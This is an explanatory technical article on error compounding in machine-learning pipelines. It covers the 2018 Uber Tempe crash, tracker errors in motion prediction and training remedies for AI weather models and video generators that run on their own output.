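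At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer to the right of the woman, whom it treated as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds she was moving into that space, and the plan no longer worked.

Because of the false predictions, the system recognised the emergency too late to stop the car in time. It limited its braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so a car at 44.6 mph would need about 42 metres to stop. Judging by the logged speeds, the car was about 47 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash, when the system expected the "bicycle" to stay in the next lane. When the system recognised the emergency, about 22 metres remained.

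The system had the earlier positions, but a design rule withheld them from the path prediction. Retraining could not have fixed this while the rule stayed in place. The NTSB also attributes the system's failure to classify the woman as a pedestrian to its design, which did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path correctly and braked in time. But because this version also classified her correctly, the simulation doesn't show how much the retained history would have helped by itself.

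### The other causes in Tempe

The NTSB concluded that the crash was probably caused by the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

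Other design choices made the outcome worse. After recognising an emergency, the system withheld braking for one second to avoid reacting violently to false alarms. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision, the system only sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, this feature avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

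### Motion prediction with a real tracker

Researchers usually develop motion predictors on clean tracks, which contain no detection or tracking errors. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) argues that tests need to include these errors and calls for a benchmark that does.

Trabelsi, Beveridge and Blanchard (2021), in *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used data from Lyft's test cars in Palo Alto, California, to measure the effect of tracking errors. They trained three neural networks to predict the next five seconds of movement from a map and one second of past positions. The first network received the past positions without information about which position belonged to which object. The second received arrows linking each past position to the object's present one. The third, a hybrid, added an LSTM that processed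 each object's history.

The table gives the distance in metres between predicted and true positions, both averaged over the five seconds and at the end. The real tracker won a public tracking competition.

| Network | Average error, dataset's tracks | Average error, real tracker | Final error, dataset's tracks | Final error, real tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identities | 1.379 | 1.379 | 2.577 | 2.577 |
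| Arrows | 1.328 | 1.478 | 2.556 | 3.013 |
| Hybrid | 1.345 | 1.485 | 2.552 | 2.987 |

With the dataset's tracks, using identities reduced the average error by 2% to 4%. Switching to the real tracker raised the error of the two networks that used identities by 10% to 11%, making them less accurate than the network that didn't use identities. Trabelsi and colleagues don't state whether they retrained the networks on the tracker's output, so we can't tell how much of the increase is information loss and how much is mismatch loss.

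Correct identities helped prediction most in crowds, where trackers also most often confuse one object with another. Among objects moving faster than 3 metres per second with a neighbour less than 4 metres away, the network without identities did worst when the other two had the dataset's tracks. When they had the real tracker's output instead, it did best, with an average error of 2.06 metres against 2.18 for the network with arrows.

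In a separate test, Trabelsi and colleagues artificially swapped identities. The networks that used identities became less accurate than the others once the chance of a swap exceeded about 0.8% per track. At a 1% chance, single-frame swaps raised the hybrid's average error from 1.345 to 1.485 metres. This implies either that predictions for the affected tracks worsened by about 14 metres on average or that swaps affected more than 1% of tracks.

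### Training on tracker output

Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) used matched training in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*. Their data came from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. In one experiment they smoothed the annotated vehicle positions with a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from the previous ones. In another they ran a leading detector and tracker on the raw lidar data, then trained and tested the predictors on the output. They always measured prediction errors against the true future positions.

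| Predictor | 1 second ahead, annotated positions | 1 second ahead, real tracker | 3 seconds ahead, annotated positions | 3 seconds ahead, real tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.46 m | 1.02 m | 2.34 m | 3.66 m |
| With tracker uncertainty | 0.45 m | 0.78 m | 2.12 m | 3.09 m |

Trajectron++ is a widely used predictor, and the version in the second row also receives the tracker's own estimate of its error. For predictions three seconds ahead, using the real tracker raised the error of Trajectron++ by 56% and that of the other version by 46%. Both were trained on the tracker's output, so most of the increase probably comes from information lost in tracking. The experiment didn't include a predictor trained on clean inputs and tested on the same tracker's output, so it doesn't show how much training on that output reduced the error.

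The increase is much larger than in the Lyft experiment. A likely reason is that Trabelsi and colleagues changed only how the tracker linked positions, while Ivanovic and colleagues also replaced the positions with a detector's estimates.

*Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs* (Xu et al., 2023) also found a substantial drop in accuracy when predictors received the output of real detectors and trackers. Simply fine-tuning the predictors on that output did not close the gap. The paper concluded that the kind of error matters as well as its size.

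### Training with artificial errors

Noise injection takes less work than running a detector and tracker over the training data. Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma (2024) used it in *RealTraj* to predict pedestrians' movements. Their network takes detections that haven't been linked into tracks, so swapped identities can't affect it. They pre-trained it on 2,000 sequences from a crowd simulator, hiding some detections and adding random noise to others. They trained it to predict movement, match detections of the same person, fill in the hidden positions and correct the noisy ones. They then fine-tuned it on accurate detections of real people.

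The table shows average errors in metres on JRDB, a dataset that a mobile robot recorded among pedestrians. Fujii and colleagues simulated the errors in the last two columns.

| Pre-training tasks | Complete inputs | Missed detections | Position noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Predict movement and match identities | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| The same, and correct noisy positions | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
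| The same, and fill in hidden positions | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| All four tasks | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

With both repair tasks added, missed detections increased the error by 0.06 metres instead of 0.10, and position noise increased it by 0.07 instead of 0.13. Training the network to fill in hidden positions protected it against position noise better than training it to correct that noise. The repair tasks also improved predictions from complete inputs, so part of the gain seems to come from learning more about how people move rather than from training on similar errors.

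*RealTraj* was also tested on a public benchmark with missing positions. Its average error was 0.30 metres, counting the best of 20 predictions for each person. The best competitor, which used a separate model to fill the gaps, averaged 0.45 metres. Most of this difference came from one of the five scenes. Over the other four, *RealTraj* averaged about 0.34 metres and the competitor about 0.38.

So training with artificial errors removed almost half of the loss that such errors caused in use. Real errors are harder to imitate. A pedestrian who walks behind a van disappears for many frames in a row, and a detector may misplace the same car in the same direction for seconds. Neither Fujii and colleagues nor Ivanovic and colleagues compared a predictor trained with artificial noise to one trained on tracker output, with both tested on the same real tracker. So their results don't show that noise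 injection can replace real tracker output in training, and even training on real tracker output left a large gap.

Adding noise in training can also make a model slightly worse. It did so for SpaceDrive, a driving model that uses estimated depth, the distance from the camera to the objects in view. The same noise in the depth estimates barely affected the model in use.

One possible reason is that mismatch loss is tiny when errors are small compared with the variation in the input. If depths vary by 15 metres and the errors by 1 metre, the mismatch loss in the linear case is only 1/225 of the information loss. Retraining can then recover almost nothing, while the noise still makes the original relationship harder to learn. The model may also have relied more on its camera images than on the depth.

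### Passing uncertainty forward

A tracker usually estimates how uncertain each position is, but most predictors receive only the most likely position and treat it as exact, as in certainty equivalence. The planner may then overestimate how much free space the car has.

Ivanovic and colleagues built a version of Trajectron++ that takes the tracker's uncertainty as an extra input, but found that this input alone didn't make the predictions less confident. Trajectron++ is trained to maximise the probability it assigns to the true future position, and for any single example that probability is highest when the prediction is exactly right and has almost no spread. They therefore added a penalty for predictions whose distribution differs from one centred on the true position, with the tracker's uncertainty as its spread.

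This explanation is incomplete. Averaged over many examples with the same input, a model does best on the original objective when its predicted spread matches the actual errors. The overconfidence probably comes from overfitting to a limited set of examples, and the penalty counteracts this.

The penalty greatly improved the spread. For predictions three seconds ahead using the real tracker, the region that should have contained the true position 99% of the time contained it only 21% of the time for Trajectron++ and 67% for the new version. With annotated positions, the figures were 53% and 62%. Real tracker errors made Trajectron++ far more overconfident but hardly affected the new version, which was overconfident with both kinds of input. The change didn't always improve accuracy. On two sets of pedestrian data, the error after 4.8 seconds rose from 1.13 to 1.16 metres.

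Overconfidence is dangerous for a planner that uses the predicted spread directly. Suppose the planner must stay outside a region calculated to contain the other car's centre with 95% probability. If the predicted spread is half the true one, the region contains the centre only 53% of the time.

In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) tested a planner of this type with three predictors in nuPlan, a driving simulator in which other vehicles react to the car. Trajectron++ receives a single class for each object. HAICU is almost identical but receives a probability for every class, such as 50% bicycle and 50% pedestrian. The third assumes that every object keeps its current velocity. The table shows results for predictions eight seconds ahead. The position error is that of the best of five predictions.

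| Predictor | Average position error | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 4.71 m | 0.55 |
| HAICU | 5.70 m | 0.79 |
| Constant velocity | 3.87 m | 0.72 |

HAICU had the largest position error but the best driving score. Shah and colleagues attribute this to its better-shaped distributions, which gave the true outcomes a much higher probability than those of Trajectron++. But the two models scored equally on another measure of calibration at eight seconds. HAICU's 0.07 lead over constant velocity could also be due to chance, because each score has a standard error of about 0.04.

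The result is weak evidence for passing class uncertainty forward, because nuPlan supplies no class probabilities. HAICU was trained on a dataset that contained them but received none during the driving test. Its advantage must come from something it learned in training, or from another difference between the trained models.

Shah and colleagues also rescaled the predicted variances before giving them to the planner. HAICU scored 0.77 with a third of the original variance, 0.73 with the original and 0.64 with five times as much. The difference between 0.77 and 0.73 is within the margin of error, but the drop to 0.64 suggests that too much caution can also lower the driving score. Trajectron++ scored no higher than 0.58 at any scale, so a spread that was too wide or too narrow doesn't fully explain its weakness.

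### Training all the stages together

Another remedy is to train the stages as one network. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes systems that predict future paths directly from sensor data, without hand-designed steps in between. Other systems keep recognisable stages but train them jointly, as UniAD does with detection, tracking, prediction and planning.

Joint training uses errors in the predicted path to adjust both the detector and the predictor, much as decision-focused learning uses the cost of the schedule to adjust a demand forecaster. The detector can therefore learn which errors matter for prediction. The predictor trains on the detector's actual errors, which should reduce mismatch loss. Joint training can also reduce information loss, because the detector can pass on details that a list of boxes omits, such as a pedestrian's posture or signs that an object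 might be either a bicycle or a person.

*Hard Cases Detection in Motion Prediction by Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2024) presents joint training as an answer to accumulated errors and lost information, but doesn't measure either. Ivanovic and colleagues object that jointly trained systems handle uncertainty only implicitly, which makes it hard to examine how a perception error affected the rest of the system. After the Tempe crash, investigators could see the assigned class and predicted path at each moment. A jointly trained network may have no such record unless its developers keep these intermediate outputs.

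Joint training also makes a system depend on the sensors it was trained with. Zhu and colleagues tested a published planner that works directly from camera images on a different car, where it scored 0.623 out of 1 on recorded drives. When they altered the images to look as if they came from the planner's original camera, the score rose to 0.691 without retraining. The change of camera had lowered the planner's score even though it had no separate detector that could pass it wrong boxes.

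### Better detection without better driving

Zhu and colleagues also measured how detection errors affect driving in a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what happens next. They tested two planners: PDM-Closed, which follows hand-written rules, and Diffusion Planner, a neural network. Each planner received either the true objects within the cameras' view or the output of one of three detectors. The test used streets recorded during a 13-kilometre drive. Each event lasted 16 seconds, and the planner chose a new path every half-second. An event counted as a success if the car caused no collision, stayed on the road, obeyed the traffic rules and didn't stall.

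They tested each detector as published and after adapting it to the new car's cameras. The detection score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the vehicles and reports fewer false ones.

| Objects given to the planner | Detection score | PDM-Closed success | Diffusion Planner success |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | – | 89.7% | 56.8% |
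| StreamPETR, as published | 0.029 | 71.4% | 48.0% |
| StreamPETR, adapted | 0.450 | 79.9% | 60.7% |
| Sparse4D, as published | 0.346 | 79.9% | 56.1% |
| Sparse4D, adapted | 0.446 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| Autoware's detector, as published | 0.204 | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| Autoware's detector, adapted | 0.405 | 82.4% | 58.9% |

For PDM-Closed, adaptation helped with all three detectors, mainly by preventing collisions. Its best result with detected objects was still 7.3 percentage points below its result with true ones, and it caused collisions in 12.7% of events instead of 6.9%.

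The detection score poorly predicted the size of the benefit. Adapting Sparse4D raised its score by 0.100 but PDM-Closed's success by only 0.6 points. Of the three adapted detectors, Autoware's had the lowest score but gave PDM-Closed its best result. With Diffusion Planner, doubling that detector's score reduced success from 59.4% to 58.9%.

Diffusion Planner did better with four of the six sets of detections than with the true objects. It failed in 43% of events even with perfect information, so its own planning mistakes probably limit it more than errors in its inputs do, and wrong inputs can therefore push it towards a better choice by accident. Small differences may also be due to chance, because events began every second and lasted 16 seconds, so neighbouring events overlapped heavily.

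The detection score leaves out much of what a planner needs. It gives every vehicle within 50 metres the same weight, though only a few affect the car's path. Suppose there are 20 vehicles nearby. A detector that misses only the one directly ahead will score better than a detector that finds that vehicle and 11 others, but the car will drive worse with the first detector. The score also averages over several definitions of a correct position, the loosest of which allows an error of up to 4 metres. That's wider than a traffic lane, so a detection can count as correct even if it places a vehicle in the wrong lane.

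The score also averages over all confidence thresholds for accepting a detection, while the planner receives only detections above one fixed threshold. It doesn't account for speed either, so a detector isn't penalized for making parked cars appear to move. However, a planner can still succeed often with a detector that scores very poorly. StreamPETR as published detected almost nothing correctly, yet PDM-Closed succeeded in 71.4% of events with it, presumably because many events required little reaction to other vehicles. A run with no detections would have shown how many events the planner could handle without reacting to other vehicles.

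Better scores for planners can mislead in the same way. When Zhu and colleagues trained a camera-based planner to score higher on recorded drives, its score rose from 0.784 to 0.809, but its success rate in a separate closed-loop test fell from 84.4% to 78.1%. The planner tended to begin each plan about 0.7 metres per second faster than the car was going. This hardly affected the score of a single plan, but in the closed-loop test each plan started from the speed the previous one had left, so the excess built up.

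## Weather models and other simulators that run on their own output

In the closed-loop driving tests, excess speed built up from one plan to the next, but the planner still received new observations of the road. An AI weather model gets no new observations during a forecast, so after the first steps its only information about the weather is its own output.

### From six hours to ten days

*GraphCast* (2022) describes a typical design. The model takes the current state of the global atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then repeats the calculation with this prediction as the current state, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. The first step uses two states estimated from observations, the second uses one estimate and one prediction, and every later step uses only predictions.

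Developers train learned weather models mainly on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis of the weather since 1940. In single-step training, every input comes from the reanalysis, so the model never receives its own predictions.

A model can have a small error after one step and a large error after many. Siddiqui, Kossaifi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the design space of deep-learning-based weather forecasting systems*, trained many network designs on the same ERA5 data for the same number of passes. They measured the root-mean-square error over 73 standardised variables, for which always predicting the long-term average would give an error of about 1. Two of the designs, Pangu-Weather and a ResNet-50, had almost the same error after one six-hour step, 0.204 and 0.199. After ten days, or forty steps, their errors were 3.04 and 0.89. The error of a third design, UNO, rose from 0.243 to more than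 680,000 over the same period. The training was short, so these figures are a poor guide to how the published models perform.

### A different starting point in service

Forecasters can't start a real-time forecast from ERA5, because even its preliminary version appears about five days late. In operational use, the learned model starts from an operational analysis, a weather centre's real-time estimate of the atmosphere. The centre makes this analysis with a different version of the physical model than ERA5 uses, at a different resolution and with different processing of the observations. This creates a second mismatch, separate from the one that arises during the rollout.

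Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*, measured its effect on Aurora, Microsoft's weather model. They ran 24 forecasts for dates in 2023, starting from ERA5 and from the analysis of the US Global Forecast System (GFS). The table gives the typical error, in metres, in the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa.

| Forecast length | From ERA5 | From GFS | From GFS, fitted to observations at the start | From GFS, fitted also to observations 6 hours later |
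|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5.95 | 12.17 | 9.16 | 6.62 |
| 3 days | 17.70 | 24.92 | 22.39 | 19.39 |
| 7 days | 61.33 | 66.21 | 65.17 | 62.48 |
| 9 days | 79.10 | 84.43 | 85.21 | 81.82 |

Starting a forecast from GFS doubled the error after one day but raised it by only 7% after nine days, when other errors had grown much larger. The doubling probably overstates the accuracy lost to the mismatch, because Seo and colleagues scored every forecast against ERA5. Where GFS and ERA5 disagree, a forecast that starts from GFS scores worse even if GFS is right.

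The method in the last two columns corrects the input instead of the model. It adds a correction to the GFS state from six hours before the start, then runs Aurora forward. A second network converts Aurora's output into the readings that weather stations, balloons and satellites should report. The method compares these with the real readings and adjusts the correction to reduce the difference. It repeats this 100 times without changing Aurora's weights.

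When it used only observations from the start of the forecast, the correction closed about half of the gap after one day and none of it after nine days. Adding observations from six hours later closed about nine-tenths of the one-day gap, but a forecaster would have to wait for them, and they cover part of the period that the forecast is meant to predict. The first version is therefore the fairer guide to what the correction can achieve.

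*WeatherBench 2* (2023), a standard comparison of AI weather models, found that scores were very similar whether the models started from ERA5 or from ECMWF's operational analysis. This was true of both GraphCast, which its developers had fine-tuned on operational data, and Pangu-Weather, which had no fine-tuning. One likely reason is that ECMWF produces both datasets with versions of the same physical model, while GFS comes from a different centre.

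The kind of error in the starting state also affects the forecast. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) added random noise to the state from which a model predicted the 2018 hurricane. When the noise had a nonzero average, the forecasts became nonsensical within a few steps. A network can average out independent errors at neighbouring grid points, but not an error they all share.

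### Fine-tuning on operational data

ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, learns from both ERA5 and operational analyses. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes 260,000 training updates on ERA5, followed by about 7,900 fine-tuning updates on operational analyses from 2016 to 2022. The previous version had used only two years of operational analyses. Scores improved by around 4% to 6% over that version, and Moldovan and colleagues attribute most of the gain outside rainfall to the larger training set and the more recent analyses. They didn't test a version that differed only in its operational data, so the separate effect of fine-tuning is unknown. They recommend repeating the fine-tuning regularly because each upgrade of the physical model changes the analyses, a problem that MOS equations also had.

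Fine-tuning also ties a model to one data source. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) therefore presents two versions of a model for forecasts several weeks ahead, one fine-tuned on operational analyses and one trained only on ERA5. Developers can instead change only the part of the network that reads the data. For *WeatherMesh-3* (2025), they trained the model on ERA5, then replaced its input network with two new ones, one for the ECMWF analyses and one for the GFS analyses. BiasCast's retrained input layers served a similar purpose for rivers.

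None of these methods can supply information that the analysis lacks. The analyses for *WeatherNext 3* (2026) become available about five hours late, so the model also uses 12 satellite images taken an hour apart, the latest less than an hour old.

### What noise injection does

The rollout creates its own mismatch, and adding noise to the training inputs is the simplest remedy. Christopher Bishop explained the effect in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995). Let f be the model, x the true input, y the target and ε random noise with mean zero and a small variance σ² in each input. To a first approximation, the noise changes the prediction by ε·∇f(x), where the gradient ∇f measures how strongly the output reacts to each input. Squaring the model's miss and averaging over the noise gives:

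E[(f(x + ε) − y)²] ≈ E[(f(x) − y)²] + σ²·E‖∇f(x)‖²

The product of the original miss and the noise term disappears because the noise averages zero. Another term of order σ² depends on the curvature of f, but it vanishes when the model predicts the average outcome for each input. Training with noise is therefore roughly the same as training on clean inputs with a penalty on steep responses. This penalty lowers the model's stretch factor L in the rollout bound.

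Suppose a quantity grows by a factor of 1.05 at each step, and the training inputs have a variance of 1. If noise with a variance of 0.1 is added to those inputs, the model learns the factor a that minimises (1.05 − a)² + 0.1a², which is 1.05/1.1, or about 0.95. This is the same flattening that noisy inputs caused in the earlier examples.

This much noise makes the rollout stable. An error of 0.1 in the starting value shrinks to 0.04 after 20 steps, whereas with the correct factor it would grow to 0.27. But the model also loses the real growth, so for a quantity that starts at exactly 1 and should reach 2.65 after 20 steps, it predicts 0.39.

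Developers use far less noise. *Mamba-Assisted Non-Markovian Closure for Reduced-Order Modeling* (2026) describes adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005 to inputs scaled to a standard deviation of about 1. The inputs are clean for the first 10% of training, noisy for the next 70%, and clean again for the last 20%. The targets stay clean throughout, so the model learns to predict the correct next state from a slightly wrong one.

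Such small noise can still matter because a simulator has many inputs. The attenuation formula gives the effect of noise of variance N on an independent pattern of variance S, whose slope is multiplied by S/(S + N). N is 0.00000025 with this schedule, so the slope for a pattern with a variance of 1 is almost unchanged, while the slope for one with a variance of 0.00000001 falls to 4% of its original value.

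Clean training data provide the least information about how a model should respond to patterns that almost never occur in them, such as a fine checkerboard in the temperature field. A rollout can produce such patterns and then amplify them. Adding a little noise to the training inputs teaches the model to ignore these patterns and leaves its response to real weather almost unchanged.

In the linear example at the start, matched training made predictions from accurate inputs worse. With more flexible models and limited data, training with noise can improve those predictions. In *Identify Then Realize*, Li, Moyer and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict the motion of physical systems, such as planets, from incomplete observations. Models trained on noisy observations made better forecasts even when given clean observations. Adding noise only at test time didn't help, so the benefit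 came from the noise's effect on learning.

*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that alternated between clean and noisy passes through the data. They did better on clean test data than networks trained only on clean data, and better than networks that switched from noisy to clean data just once. Bishop's penalty is a plausible explanation, since it keeps a model from learning steep responses to chance patterns in the training set.

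### Three ways to prepare a model for its own errors

Two other methods use the model's actual errors instead of imitating them with noise. In the following steps, x₀, x₁ and x₂ are successive true states.

1. **Noise injection:** add random noise to x₁, predict the next state from the result, and adjust the weights to bring the prediction closer to x₂.
2. **Pushforward:** predict x₁ from x₀, feed that prediction back into the model as if it were data, and adjust the weights to bring the second prediction closer to x₂. The adjustment ignores how the weights affected the first prediction.
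3. **Multi-step training:** make the same two predictions, or a longer chain, and adjust the weights according to their effect on every step.

In *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (2020), Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues simulated water, sand and other materials as thousands of particles. During training, they added noise to each particle's recent motion and let it accumulate from one time step to the next, much as errors do in a rollout. When they varied only the amount of noise, an intermediate amount gave the best rollouts. Single-step accuracy fell as the noise increased, because the inputs for the single-step test were clean.

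*Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers* (Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling, 2022) introduced the pushforward trick for networks that solve the equations of fluids and waves. The trick is matched training in the strict sense, because the training inputs contain the model's current errors, which change as the model learns. In the paper's tests, it helped rollouts stay close to the true solution for longer.

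Multi-step training can also make an early prediction more useful to later steps, which pushforward can't do. But the computer has to store or recompute the intermediate results of every step. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that this can take too much memory for large models, so some developers backpropagate through only the last step.

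GraphCast's developers limited the computation needed for training by adding long rollouts only at the end. They trained the model on single steps for 300,000 updates, then lengthened the rollout by one step every 1,000 updates until it reached 12 steps, or three days. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) followed the same procedure in *AIFS* for an early version of ECMWF's model.

Siddiqui and colleagues compared noise with multi-step training on the same network. They used smooth noise (Perlin noise), which varies gradually across the map, and independent noise, which differs at every grid point. The last three rows of the table show the single-step network after further training.

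| Training | Error after 1 day | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 0.301 | 0.687 | 1.035 |
| Single steps, independent noise | 0.312 | 0.687 | 1.002 |
| Single steps, smooth noise | 0.299 | 0.676 | 0.935 |
| Then two steps | 0.296 | 0.613 | 0.764 |
| Then four steps | 0.347 | 0.650 | 0.751 |
| Then two steps, then four | 0.273 | 0.514 | 0.711 |

Multi-step training reduced the ten-day error by almost a third, about three times as much as smooth noise did. Smooth noise probably did better than independent noise because a weather model's own errors also extend over whole regions.

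The multi-step networks' longer training explains little of their lead. In a related experiment, more single-step training lowered the ten-day error only from 0.913 to 0.907, while the same amount of two-step training lowered it to 0.773. The two-step network had a larger error at six hours, 0.206 compared with 0.176, so two-step training made it somewhat less accurate on clean inputs but more accurate on its own output.

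Part of the gain from noise came from damping the forecasts. Smooth noise reduced the ten-day error but also reduced the correlation between the forecasts and the weather, from 0.588 to 0.574, so the forecasts had become less extreme or less biased without getting better at placing highs and lows. In a larger network, though, smooth noise raised the correlation from 0.573 to 0.604. Two-step and then four-step training raised the smaller network's correlation to 0.697.

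Lengthening the training rollouts gradually also helped. When the larger network went directly from one-step to four-step training, with a penalty on errors at every step, its ten-day correlation was only 0.23. With two-step training in between, it reached 0.70. Early in training, a four-step rollout may contain such large errors that the model learns little from it.

A network trained to predict 24 hours at a time takes fewer steps than a six-hour network, which gives errors fewer chances to compound. Its ten-day error was still 1.226, worse than that of the six-hour network without any multi-step training. A day's change in the weather is harder to learn than six hours' change, and here that added more error than taking fewer steps prevented.

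### Why forecasts become blurred

As a side effect, multi-step training with squared error favors blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm will lower the pressure by 20 hPa at one of two places, with equal probability. A forecast that puts the whole storm at one place is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 hPa at both places the other half, so its total squared error is either 0 or 800 and averages 400. A forecast of a 10 hPa drop at both places always has a total squared error of 200, so it scores better even though it describes weather that can't happen.

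A storm's position is nearly certain six hours ahead, so there is little to blur. It is much less certain three days ahead, and a model trained on its three-day error learns to blur its forecasts by averaging over the possibilities. Moldovan and colleagues found that multi-step training increased the blurring already present from single-step training. They chose a milder schedule than some other developers, accepting somewhat lower accuracy on the usual scores to keep forecasts more realistic. Their model, AIFS, still predicts too few days with more than 10 mm of rain and too few completely clear or overcast skies.

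Lang and colleagues found that the 2024 version of AIFS located tropical cyclones more accurately than ECMWF's physical model but made them too weak. Some of this weakness may come from the training data, because cyclones are also too weak in ERA5 and the operational analyses.

Long-range MOS forecasts lost sharpness for the same reason. In a rollout, however, the model also takes the blurred state as its next input. Two half-strength storms don't develop as one full-strength storm would, so the model has to learn how averages of possible weather evolve.

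Probabilistic models avoid the blur by producing one possible outcome at a time. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a weather state through a series of small corrections. In the example, about half of its runs would put the whole storm in one place, and the rest would put it in the other. Siddiqui and colleagues note that GenCast avoids the over-smoothing of GraphCast and works well even without multi-step fine-tuning.

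Other models make several forecasts at once and train on the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½·E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two independent forecasts from the model, y is the outcome, and lower scores are better. At each of the two places, the storm will either lower the pressure by 20 hPa or leave it unchanged. If every forecast is for a drop of 10 hPa, the first term is 10 and the second is zero. If half the forecasts are for 20 and half are for zero, the first term is still 10, but the second subtracts 5. Sharp forecasts that differ from each other therefore score better than blurred ones that agree. ECMWF uses this score to train the ensemble version of AIFS.

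### Rollouts of two years

Lehmann and colleagues ran nine AI models far beyond the usual ten or fifteen days. The runs started on 1 January 2021 and covered two years, or 2,920 steps of six hours. They counted a variable as blowing up when its highest or lowest value anywhere on Earth started to grow exponentially. They counted a model as losing the seasons when its large-scale patterns stayed well outside the range of past years for at least 45 days.

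| Model | Days to blow-up, 500 hPa height | Days to blow-up, surface temperature | Days to loss of seasons, surface temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | none | none | none |
| SFNO | none | none | none |
| DLESyM | none | none | none |
| Pangu-Weather | none | none | 181 |
| FuXi | 491 | 431 | 185 |
| GraphCast | 274 | 360 | 228 |
| GenCast | 71 | 76 | 96 |
| AIFS | 16 | 41 | 599 |
| FourCastNet | 9 | 8 | 60 |

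AIFS can blow up after 16 days and still reproduce the seasons for much longer because the blow-up is local at first. The blow-up also matters little for ECMWF's ten-day forecasts with the model. However, GraphCast and AIFS were both trained on 12-step rollouts, which cover three days, and learning to handle their own errors over that period didn't make them stable for months. GenCast also blew up, despite its sharp forecasts.

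In GraphCast and AIFS, the instability began with too much variation at the smallest scales, which then spread to larger ones. Before GraphCast blew up, its 500 hPa temperature field had 80 times as much small-scale energy as ERA5's. Aurora's had only 0.3 times as much at the end of its run. Most fields from the stable models were too smooth, which fits the simple example where a factor below 1 removed real growth along with errors.

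Lehmann and colleagues also trained smaller versions of Aurora to find out what made it stable. Changing the attention windows, the normalisation or the number of atmospheric levels didn't affect stability. Without the date as an input, the model stayed stable but no longer reproduced the seasons. The tests covered only Aurora's general type of network.

### Realistic weather from random inputs

To test how weather models respond to bad inputs, Lehmann and colleagues added noise as large as each variable's normal variation. GraphCast amplified the errors, while Aurora and SFNO removed the noise and returned to realistic weather. Even when given a picture of a cat instead of weather data, Aurora produced realistic maps within about 50 steps, or 12 days.

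Aurora needed correct fixed inputs to do so. When the researchers randomised the land-sea map, soil types and terrain, its output stayed noisy or became noisy.

Random inputs contain no information about today's weather, so a model started from them can produce weather that is plausible for the time of year but not an accurate forecast. When Lehmann and colleagues started five runs from different noise, each run developed different weather. For surface variables, the differences between runs were about as large as the normal variation in the training data.

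Such a forecast has about twice the mean squared error of the seasonal average, as raw weather forecasts do at very long range. Aurora's state resembles its training data again, which removes the mismatch, but it no longer contains any information about the actual weather.

The same thing happens more gradually with partly noisy inputs. Over the first ten days, the difference between a noisy rollout and a clean one first fell as the models removed the noise. It then rose as the two rollouts developed different weather.

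A model's tendency to produce plausible weather can even override correct data. Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora and AIFS the real state of the atmosphere on 1 January but labelled it 1 June. Within days, both models' forecasts had shifted to temperatures typical of June.

Climate questions are about how often something happens rather than when, so realistic weather may be enough to answer them. In ten-year rollouts, Aurora, SFNO and DLESyM produced plausible heat and cold. Over the first four years, hot events were 0.7 to 1.1 times as common as in ERA5, and usually too rare. But these models learned from past weather, so the test doesn't show how they would behave in a warmer climate.

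### Drift in generated video

A video generator that produces one frame after another has the same problem. Small flaws in one frame become part of the input for the next, and after a while colours shift and objects lose their shape.

GameNGen, which Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues presented in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (2024), simulates the video game *Doom* at 20 frames a second. It predicts each frame from the player's actions and the previous 64 frames. In a version trained without added noise, the picture deteriorated quickly after 20 to 30 frames, or 1 to 1.5 seconds of play.

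The developers therefore added varying amounts of noise to the earlier frames during training and told the model how much they had added. The model learned to correct flawed frames, and this information let it rely more on clean ones. When people compared clips of about three seconds with the real game, they identified the real one only 60% of the time, but clips that short can't reveal slow drift.

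*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead has a video model generate whole clips from its own output during training, as it will in use. The method scores each clip as a whole on whether it looks like real video, rather than comparing it frame by frame with a particular real video, because a generated scene can develop differently and still be realistic. This also avoids the blurring that squared error causes.

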